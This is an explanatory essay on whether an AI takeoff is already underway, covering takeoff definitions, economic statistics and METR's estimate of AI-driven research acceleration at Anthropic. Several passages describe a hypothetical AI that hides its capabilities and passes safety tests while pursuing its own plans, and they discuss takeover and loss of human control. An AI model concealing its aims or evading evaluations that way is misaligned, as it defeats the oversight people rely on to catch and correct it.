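# Could an AI takeoff already be underway, and what should a person do if it is?

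## What does it mean to say that an AI takeoff has already begun?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at key tasks to abilities that dominate the course of events. The research group AI Impacts defines it more loosely as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the wiki of the internet forum LessWrong, defines it as a process that starts when an AI crosses some threshold of capability, often "human-level", and ends when the AI can control the fate of civilization. People usually imagine a takeoff happening through AI speeding up its own development.

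Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces that idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a better one, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". This mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the work of building better AI, which then does that work better still. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes a closed loop in which version one of a model produces version two, version two produces version three, and the human engineers never have to build another. A company whose AI systems write its training software and run its experiments also has a loop, although it passes through many programs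 and, for now, many people, rather than being a single program that rewrites itself.

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to or greater than that of the industrial revolution. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress, because a world with such systems would change very quickly in other ways too.

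Takeoff also differs from takeover, though the two words appear in the same articles. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, defined takeover in a set of lectures (Christiano 2026, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In a takeover as he defines it, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and a person who wanted to stop them would fare about as well as a private citizen against the US military. A takeoff might end in a takeover or with people still in charge.

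### Slow and fast

Most of the debate about takeoff has been about its speed, and people use "slow" and "fast" in at least two incompatible ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined them by elapsed time. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020), he measures the time from when a system is roughly human-level to when its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

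*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. The four years have to end before the one year starts. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because in a growing economy, output that doubles in one year has also doubled over the four years ending with that year.

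Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Karnofsky notes that the world economy has grown a few percent a year for about two centuries, and at 3% a doubling takes about 23 years. So Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest sustained growth in the history of the world economy, and it would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's timescale. Christiano's "slow" describes how smooth the takeoff is. Raemon (2024) objects to the word for this reason in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, and adds that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time, because AI contributes to AI development early instead of only near the end.

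A smooth takeoff could take only a few years, according to Tom Davidson's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson measured from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as 20% automation. Effective compute combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. Davidson simulated how fast investment and better methods would supply that increase, and the median result was three years. A review, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though its height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next.

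### Three tests for "begun"

These definitions describe how a takeoff would unfold in much more detail than how to tell that one has started. AI Impacts concedes that the criteria for takeoff having occurred are "generally ambiguous". Three tests cover most of what people seem to mean when they say a takeoff has begun.

One sign of a takeoff is that AI measurably speeds up AI research. If self-improvement drives the takeoff, this is the earliest sign to look for, but a speedup alone is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to build without AI help. If AI help cuts that to six months, and every later generation also takes six, the pace of progress doubles once and then stays constant. If the next generation instead takes five months and the one after that four, each generation is speeding up work on the next. Only the second pattern looks like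 a takeoff, and the two are hard to tell apart for the first few generations.

People also disagree about when this process begins. In June 2026, two newspapers reported that Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 80% of the company's code the month before. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* concluded that the feedback loop "is already running at Anthropic", while noting that no AI can yet build its own successor without significant human involvement. Hindustan Times said recursive self-improvement will begin when an AI can build its successor without that involvement. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that self-improvement has no fixed starting moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has "clearly begun in earnest", with people increasingly out of the loop and each advance bringing the next one sooner.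 That seems right, but "in earnest" is vague enough that two careful observers could date that point a year or more apart.

Christiano's doubling test relies on output, which statisticians already measure, but it separates slow takeoffs from fast ones, and people now also use it to judge whether a takeoff has begun. A four-year doubling is visible only once most of the four years have passed. In a fast takeoff that doubling never comes beforehand, so flat growth figures rule out a well-advanced slow takeoff but provide very little evidence about the first months of a fast one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent, expects ordinary growth right up to a sudden end. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises another of his replies, that progress can look gradual in retrospect to someone who knows which quantity to plot, without looking gradual at the time. On the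 view Barnett labels "no takeoff", AI never pushes growth to extreme rates (Barnett suggests 30% a year as a rough line). Anyone who holds this view should expect the doubling test to stay negative forever, even in a world with superintelligent computers.

The remaining test is whether people can still change the outcome. TheZvi defines the point of no return as the time after which, for practical purposes, human decisions no longer alter how things play out. No official statistic measures this. In September 2026, Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that AI pioneers had warned that self-improving AI might close the window for action, which links this test to the research test. Their warning also implies that the window is still open.

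Two writers on an internet forum disagreed about whether takeoff has begun because they applied different tests without saying so. One argued that it has. This writer acknowledged that existing programs are not artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can), but said they have abilities that most people in the past would have taken as proof of AGI. They are also better than most humans in some areas and are raising productivity in programming and mathematics. The other writer cited Christiano's doublings, none of which has happened, and could see no effect on world output, so takeoff in that sense has not started.

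Neither writer disputed the other's observation that the programs were useful to programmers or that the economy had not doubled. They disagreed about which of these facts the word "takeoff" refers to. The second writer added that if takeoff has begun, it must be the kind Christiano would call fast, because Christiano expected weaker AI to have radically changed the world before very powerful AI arrived, and it plainly hasn't yet. Elsewhere, a third commentator quoted the same definition and announced that the early stages of a *slow* takeoff were under way, which nobody can refute until the four years are up.

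### Three versions of the hypothesis

The claim that a takeoff has begun without general recognition is really three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

The research-speedup version of the claim is that AI has already begun to speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. Similarly, a machine shop might use its lathe to cut parts for a better lathe. The gains may be small at first.

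In the hidden-AI version of the claim, an AI able to pursue large plans of its own already exists and is concealing that fact. It would be like a new employee who plans to take the client list to a rival, but in the meantime is punctual, helps colleagues and cooperates with auditors.

In the point-of-no-return version, a takeoff has begun if people have already lost most of their ability to change where AI development leads. This could happen without any visible change, just as guests at a party might still be discussing when to leave after the last train home has gone. In November 2026, one forecaster worried publicly that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. TheZvi records that somebody replied, "what if we already lost control 3 months ago?"

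A single probability for "takeoff has begun" combines these different versions of the claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person gives the research-speedup version 70%, the hidden-AI version 1% and the point-of-no-return version 10%. The chance that at least one is true is between 70% and 81%, depending on how much they overlap. That person can truthfully say that a takeoff has probably begun, but a listener who thinks this means a hidden AI will overestimate the probability the person gives that version by a factor of about 70.

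Different evidence also bears on each version. Figures on the pace of AI research bear directly on the research-speedup version. They support the hidden-AI version only slightly, by making it more likely that somebody has built a system capable enough to hide. A clean safety test should lower the probability of a hidden AI by less than one would like, because an AI that is good at hiding would also pass. Evidence for the point-of-no-return version could be that companies and governments no longer have a way to stop even if they want to, regardless of what any AI can do. If a hidden AI exists now but its makers find it and switch it off next week, the hidden-AI version would be true and the point-of-no-return version false.

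What a person should do differs just as much. If AI research is speeding itself up, there is less time to prepare than it seems, and the useful responses are to measure the speedup, publish the results and perhaps slow it. If an AI is hiding, the problem is security, and evidence that has passed through AI systems deserves less trust. If the chance to steer has gone, trying to steer is wasted effort. Someone who has good evidence of a research speedup but responds as though it were too late to steer gives up when effort may matter most.

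### Unnoticed by whom?

"Nobody has noticed" can also mean three things. The literal meaning is that no person anywhere has recognised the takeoff. For the research-speedup version, this is already false or close to it. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) told newsletter readers in May that recursive self-improvement "may already be underway". Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, which is not the same as believing in a takeoff but does suggest that the public has noticed something. The literal sense fits the other versions better, since a hidden AI is by definition not widely known about. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a collection of views on life with AI, considers the possibility that humans "lose control over the world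 without noticing it" and dwindle over a generation. TheZvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's nearer-term worry that if development goes ahead quickly, present methods of risk assessment and governance would probably not detect a loss of control until too late.

A takeoff could also be obvious to people inside AI companies but hard for everyone else to see. In November 2026, for example, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. According to Salvaggio, METR said that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence behind the estimate because it might help competitors, which left outsiders without the means to check it. Developers are also disclosing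 less in general. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which a measure of how much developers disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, with the most capable models now the least transparent.

A takeoff may also have begun even though people who have heard about it don't believe it. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay for readers who had not been paying attention to AI. TechRadar's *I tried to tell you about living in AI Time* recounts that the essay emphasized that OpenAI's coding model had helped to build itself. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, just before Covid-19 upended daily life. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, agreed that the technology was real and advancing fast, but called the comparison "fundamentally wrong". Others barely react. In *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone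 Noticing?*, the AI safety writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse told Shapira (2026) that people ought to find a phone that answers in fluent English profoundly strange, but that they seem to have got over it "extremely quickly".

Weeks and the people who shrug at their phones are both unconvinced, but Weeks looked at the evidence and rejected the inference, and may be right to. Disbelief is a failure to recognize the takeoff only if the takeoff is real, so the number of people who doubt it is not evidence that it is happening unseen.

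## How could a takeoff begin without most people noticing?

A takeoff could go unrecognised for some time even if no person or AI tried to hide it, partly because of simple arithmetic.

Suppose that AI produces goods and services worth 0.1% of the rest of the economy, and that this percentage doubles every year. The rest of the economy grows 2% in an average year, and booms and slumps typically move that figure up or down by about 1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation). The AI figures are invented, but the other two are roughly right for a rich country.

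| Year | AI output, as % of the rest of the economy | Points AI adds to that year's growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 11.6 |
| 9 | 51.2 | 20.8 |

For the first four years, the effect is well within ordinary variation. In year 5, total growth is 3.6%, which the economy would reach or beat about one year in six anyway. Growth first stands out in year 6, at 5.2%, which would happen by chance about once in fifty years. Even then, people could attribute it to something other than AI. In 2021, for example, the US economy grew about 6% just by recovering from the pandemic.

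By year 6, AI output has gone through six of the ten doublings that take it from 0.1% of the size of everything else to roughly the same size. If it doubled every three months instead of every year, the remaining four doublings would take one year, and the annual growth figures might come out after most of them had happened.

A takeoff can stay hidden this way only while people look at total output, though. Anyone who tracked AI output separately would see it double in the first year.

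### What economic statistics can miss

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) is one of the wrong numbers to watch, because the date that matters is the point of no return. More capable AI would cause both that and faster growth, but there is no particular reason for them to come at the same time. To speed up a whole economy, companies have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with firms that paid for their factories long ago. Seizing political or military power can be quicker. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is also useless for automating ordinary jobs but might be a bargain for a political faction. Kokotajlo grants that growth could instead speed up years before the point of no return.

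As a precedent, Kokotajlo pointed out that by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its old trend. A critic replied that Europe was already growing unusually fast. In the Maddison Project's historical estimates, Britain's population grew 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent was weaker than it had seemed, and that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output.

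US figures for 2026 look like the early rows of the table. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that data center construction had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or by about 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because most of the money goes on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards US output. The consultancy Capital Economics, quoted in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026), has a somewhat higher estimate, that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and will add about as much again in 2026.

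Both estimates measure what companies spend on AI and leave out what the AI does once it is running. Furman thinks AI is starting to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Output per hour grew about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. However, a measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder grew only 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise trace the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes older than generative AI. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and expect that most of the transition is still ahead.

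Unemployment isn't rising either. It fell to 4% in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and 178,000 people left the workforce. Monthly job counts are too unreliable to reveal a small effect of AI. Statisticians first put September's gain at 60,000 jobs and have since lowered it to 3,000, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026).

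The best candidate for an early effect is weaker employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. A year earlier the gap was 13%, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026). The same article reports that young workers' employment fell about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew 10% in the rest, so about half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

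Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both papers could be right, because the first measures which jobs young people hold and the second measures whether graduates have a job at all. If a graduate works in a warehouse instead of a software company, only the first measure changes.

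These figures rule out a takeoff that has already added several points to US growth or put a large share of people out of work. They are much weaker evidence against a takeoff that has so far happened inside a few companies. Furman puts current spending on data centers and their equipment at $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which implies an economy of about $34 trillion. If AI doubled the output of research teams whose work is worth $34 billion a year, and the statistics counted the whole gain immediately, it would add 0.1% of GDP, the table's starting value.

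Some economic signals are easier to see. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that US investment in AI data centers will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canal, railroad or highway booms took. Kokotajlo accepts that AI companies' share prices are a better guide than world output. Furman reports that seven companies at the center of the buildout have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT's launch, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Investors have noticed something, but they are betting on future profits, and prices would look much the same in a bubble.

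### Progress that few people see

Most people judge AI by the chatbot they use, and a chatbot can stop seeming to improve while the technology behind it improves quickly. Once a model can recommend a decent film, a much more capable model will recommend about the same film. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* described this effect in December 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. Over the previous year, the length of software task that the best model tested by METR could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. The progress was most noticeable in coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. Most people, including most journalists and policymakers, never used them. The article predicted that coding agents would become more visible in 2026, and they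 have become visible enough that newspapers now print explainers on recursive self-improvement.

Research mathematics is even further from daily life. As an example of AI speeding up research, Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars since 2000. They mention it in a footnote, which is reasonable in a paper about the US economy because a theorem adds almost nothing to this year's output. But progress on hard technical problems is what one would expect to see early on if AI were becoming able to do AI research, and a reader who doesn't know the field can't tell a historic result from a routine one. The evidence is even harder to see when the acceleration shows up mainly in models that companies haven't released.

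### Waiting for an alarm

Even people who see the evidence may wait for someone else to react. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

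Yudkowsky thinks people don't want to look panicky, so each tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AGI will never have an equivalent, because people will always be able to dispute the signs that it is coming.

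People could miss the start of a takeoff partly because each AI achievement also lowers their estimate of how hard the task was. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people saw that AI had progressed, but also that chess needs less general intelligence than many had thought. The first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated, so a sceptic can dismiss each achievement, often correctly.

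We can't rely on experts to warn us either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and helped to build the first aeroplane two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. If the people who went on to do the work were this wrong, outsiders with less information should expect to do worse. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered.

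The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, quotes the essay's warning that people who don't act under this uncertainty will at best start too late to help much, and on average will start after it is essentially over.

Examples like Wright and Fermi need care because Yudkowsky chose cases where the experts were about to be wrong. He acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when the technology really was fifty years away. An early commenter on the essay objected that seeing no sign of advanced AI is still weak evidence that there isn't any. The commenter is right, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely an outsider would be to see a sign if advanced AI existed.

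Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the role that Yudkowsky gives to alarms, noting that people often ignore real ones. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by passive actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Grace also doubts that people are waiting for an alarm about AI. Societies usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence accumulates, discussion escalates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. People stopped believing that the world was flat without a "world-is-round alarm". Grace accepts that people act less on a risk when others are watching, but thinks this slows the growth of concern rather than stopping it.

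Events since then fit Grace's account better. Concern has grown step by step, without any single event settling the argument. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* argues that the release of ChatGPT proved Yudkowsky's essay wrong in at least one important respect, because it gave people who had ignored AI a visceral sense of where it was heading and made ambitious policy proposals easier to raise. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined "We Must Act Now", a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported.

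Grace and Yudkowsky both expect people to recognize a takeoff later than the evidence justifies, but they disagree about whether that will still be in time. Gradual persuasion would be too slow if, for example, it took five years and the takeoff took three.

### Dates that historians assign later

Large changes often get a name and a starting date only long afterwards. Historians often date the start of Britain's industrial revolution to 1760. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui used the phrase "industrial revolution" in 1837, but it became standard in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines first went into commercial use, but he did not foresee the growth that followed. The historian E. A. Wrigley has pointed out that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo all expected growth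 to reach natural limits.

Historians still argue about how fast Britain's economy grew during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per head grew about 1% a year in the last two decades of the eighteenth century. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts lowered the estimate to roughly 0.35%, which nobody at the time could have told apart from the effect of good harvests. Growth in world output didn't visibly speed up until around 1850.

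The delay in recognizing the Industrial Revolution is a poor guide to AI, because eighteenth-century Britain had no national accounts and the change took generations. People at the time did notice mills, canals and steam engines, but they didn't see them as parts of a single process that would transform the world. People could fail to make that kind of connection again with AI.

Two writers have made fun of predictions of a "singularity", the moment when technology outruns human understanding, by arguing that it has already happened. The science fiction author Terry Bisson wrote, "The Singularity has already happened. We missed it." Bisson's mother grew up in a Kentucky town an overnight steamboat trip from the nearest city, and lived to fly to New York in three hours and take a phone call from Thailand. Bisson saw this change as the real break and everything since as refinement. In a 2010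 blog post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi similarly argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. In Shalizi's version, the vast, inhuman systems that process information are markets and bureaucracies.

Both are persuasive that people can live through an enormous change and treat it as ordinary life, but less persuasive that the largest change is behind us. Bisson's case that the curve has flattened depends partly on the claim that computers will never tell people anything that people haven't told them to say, and a machine that resolves an open problem in mathematics has told people something new. Bisson's mother also clearly saw the telephone, the aeroplane and the other changes she lived through over decades, and her son named them afterwards.

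### Would a real takeoff be too large to miss?

The objection that a process able to transform civilization can't stay unnoticed is right about the later stages of any takeoff that runs through the economy. In year 8 of the table, growth is over 13%, which no statistician would mistake for an ordinary good year.

The objection is much weaker against the early stage of the research-speedup version, when the change may be confined to a few companies and too small to show up in GDP. It applies to the hidden-AI version only once the AI does something large, since a capable system that is waiting has no visible effects. It is weak against the point-of-no-return version, because people may not discover that it is too late to change course until they try.

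## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If a takeoff has so far happened only inside a few companies, the people who run them should be among the first to know, and several of them say it has started. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was "past the event horizon", the edge of a black hole, beyond which nothing returns. He added that life still looked ordinary, with no robots walking the streets and people still dying of disease. In July 2026 he said again that the takeoff had started. Elon Musk has made a similar claim, as did Google's leaders in October 2026.

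Fortune (2025) reported that people on social media hotly debated Altman's essay, and it suggested that new research might prove him right. The Atlantic criticised Altman in 2026 for changing the meaning of words like "takeoff", and his essay partly supports that criticism. A takeoff ends with AI that dominates the course of events, but Altman's evidence was that AI systems were smarter than people in many ways and greatly increased their users' output, which spreadsheets also do.

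All these speakers lead companies that become more valuable when investors believe such claims, so they had a reason to make them whether or not they were true. They also see data that outsiders don't, but OpenAI's records offer little support for the 2025 version of the claim. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher was making only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, six months after Altman's essay. If AI was already speeding up AI research in June 2025, little of the speedup came from the agents that now get most of the credit.

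### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, the independent evaluator that published an estimate of Anthropic's progress in November 2026, is a much better source. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal records of test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

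METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Measuring a rate of improvement is awkward because tests wear out. Once models score close to 100% on a test, it can't register further progress, and a new test has no past scores to compare with. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by joining many tests into one scale. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that it uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods also used for scoring exams. In a standard version, each model has an ability A, each test has a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is

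score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

where s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once. Models don't all have to take the same tests, just as an examiner can compare two pupils who sat different papers if enough other pupils sat both.

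Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI, which also includes the company's internal tests. Since October 2025 its models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, measured in points per year (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A point is a unit of the index's statistical model, so gaining points twice as fast doesn't guarantee that AI models become useful twice as fast.

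Including unreleased models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR knew them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The unreleased models continue along a steeper line after the jump that came with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, which is hard to explain if that jump was the only change. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that it was. One would expect a single jump from building a bigger model, whether or not AI helped.

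In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the points quite well. dprkay accepts that METR has ruled out a jump alone.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training did not cause the doubling. AI companies were already training each generation of models with more computing power than the last, and the old rate of progress already reflected that growth. To explain the doubling, computing power would have had to grow faster than before. If it didn't, something else must have improved, such as the methods or the work of the people and programs looking for them.

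### How much of the speedup is due to AI

If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, as METR believes, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. AI has added about 15% of the old rate if the pace is only 1.3 times what it was and AI accounts for just over half of the rise, but 160% if the pace has tripled and AI accounts for 80%. METR would not find either case surprising.

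Informal polls of Anthropic staff on the company's messaging system gave a much larger number. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI, roughly double the figure from a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR found these answers hard to interpret, and there are good reasons not to rely on them. Employees have to guess how long a job would have taken without AI, and some of the jobs are ones nobody would have bothered with before. If staff do get 12 times as much done, most of the extra work isn't producing better models, since the pace of progress has only doubled.

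Counting code avoids the guesswork but raises a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard assumptions from economics, this implies coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. In a simplified version of the argument, a researcher's output depends on code raised to the power of one third, multiplied by everything else raised to the power of two thirds. Eight times as much code then doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If the exponent on code is larger, the output more than doubles.

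Kwa assumes that a line of code written with AI is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025. That could easily be wrong, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Doubling researchers' productivity also doesn't double the pace of progress if experiments still have to wait for computing power.

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's full report, which is about 100 pages long, so readers have to take the rest of METR's case largely on trust. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had cut something and whether a conclusion depended on it. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and members of METR's team still disagree about it.

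ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions and defends the cuts as a way to avoid speeding up competitors. That reason is sensible, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether the acceleration comes from a way of using AI in research or from a training method devised by people. Only the first would be evidence for a takeoff.

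### Did Anthropic only catch up?

The blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* a few days after METR's report. The index has sped up before. Epoch AI dates that speedup to April 2024 and links it to the rise of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first of these came out in September 2024, the best score has risen 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI.

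nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speedup was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show nothing similar that year. Their scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025, and as far as anyone can tell from a few noisy points they followed a straight line before the break and another straight line after it, just as OpenAI's had. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 speedup, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. If AI had since produced a second doubling on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did originally, and they aren't. Each company has had one doubling. Anthropic's could be the gain from training reasoning models on a large scale, arriving a year later than it did at OpenAI.

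METR's figures give this explanation some support. When METR included models from every developer, the speedup fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also gives three reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration: the unusually low early growth rate, the possibility that causes other than AI may have contributed more to progress than it allowed for, and the index's concentration on tasks with checkable answers.

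OpenAI's researchers also use powerful agents. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index. That is only about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured across the industry.

The comparison is weaker evidence against METR than it seems, because agents only recently became a large part of OpenAI's research. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. A trend that starts in August 2025 therefore mostly covers months when agents could not have done much.

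That defence is hard to reconcile with the other half of METR's account. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role at the end of 2025, and believes that AI's contribution has grown since. If so, and if Anthropic's scores have risen in a straight line since October 2025, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. This is possible, since a new training method gives its largest gains early, but it would be a coincidence. Otherwise, the line isn't straight and progress is still getting faster. METR considers that possible too, and cites signs that some growth rates have recently risen further as one reason it may be underestimating the acceleration.

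METR saw far more evidence than its critics, so its judgement that AI is now responsible for most of the speedup deserves weight. But a late gain from better training fits the public scores almost as well, so those scores alone don't show that METR is right.

### How much of the research AI already does

Other evidence comes from AI companies' own use of AI. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish a research task unaided.

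| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

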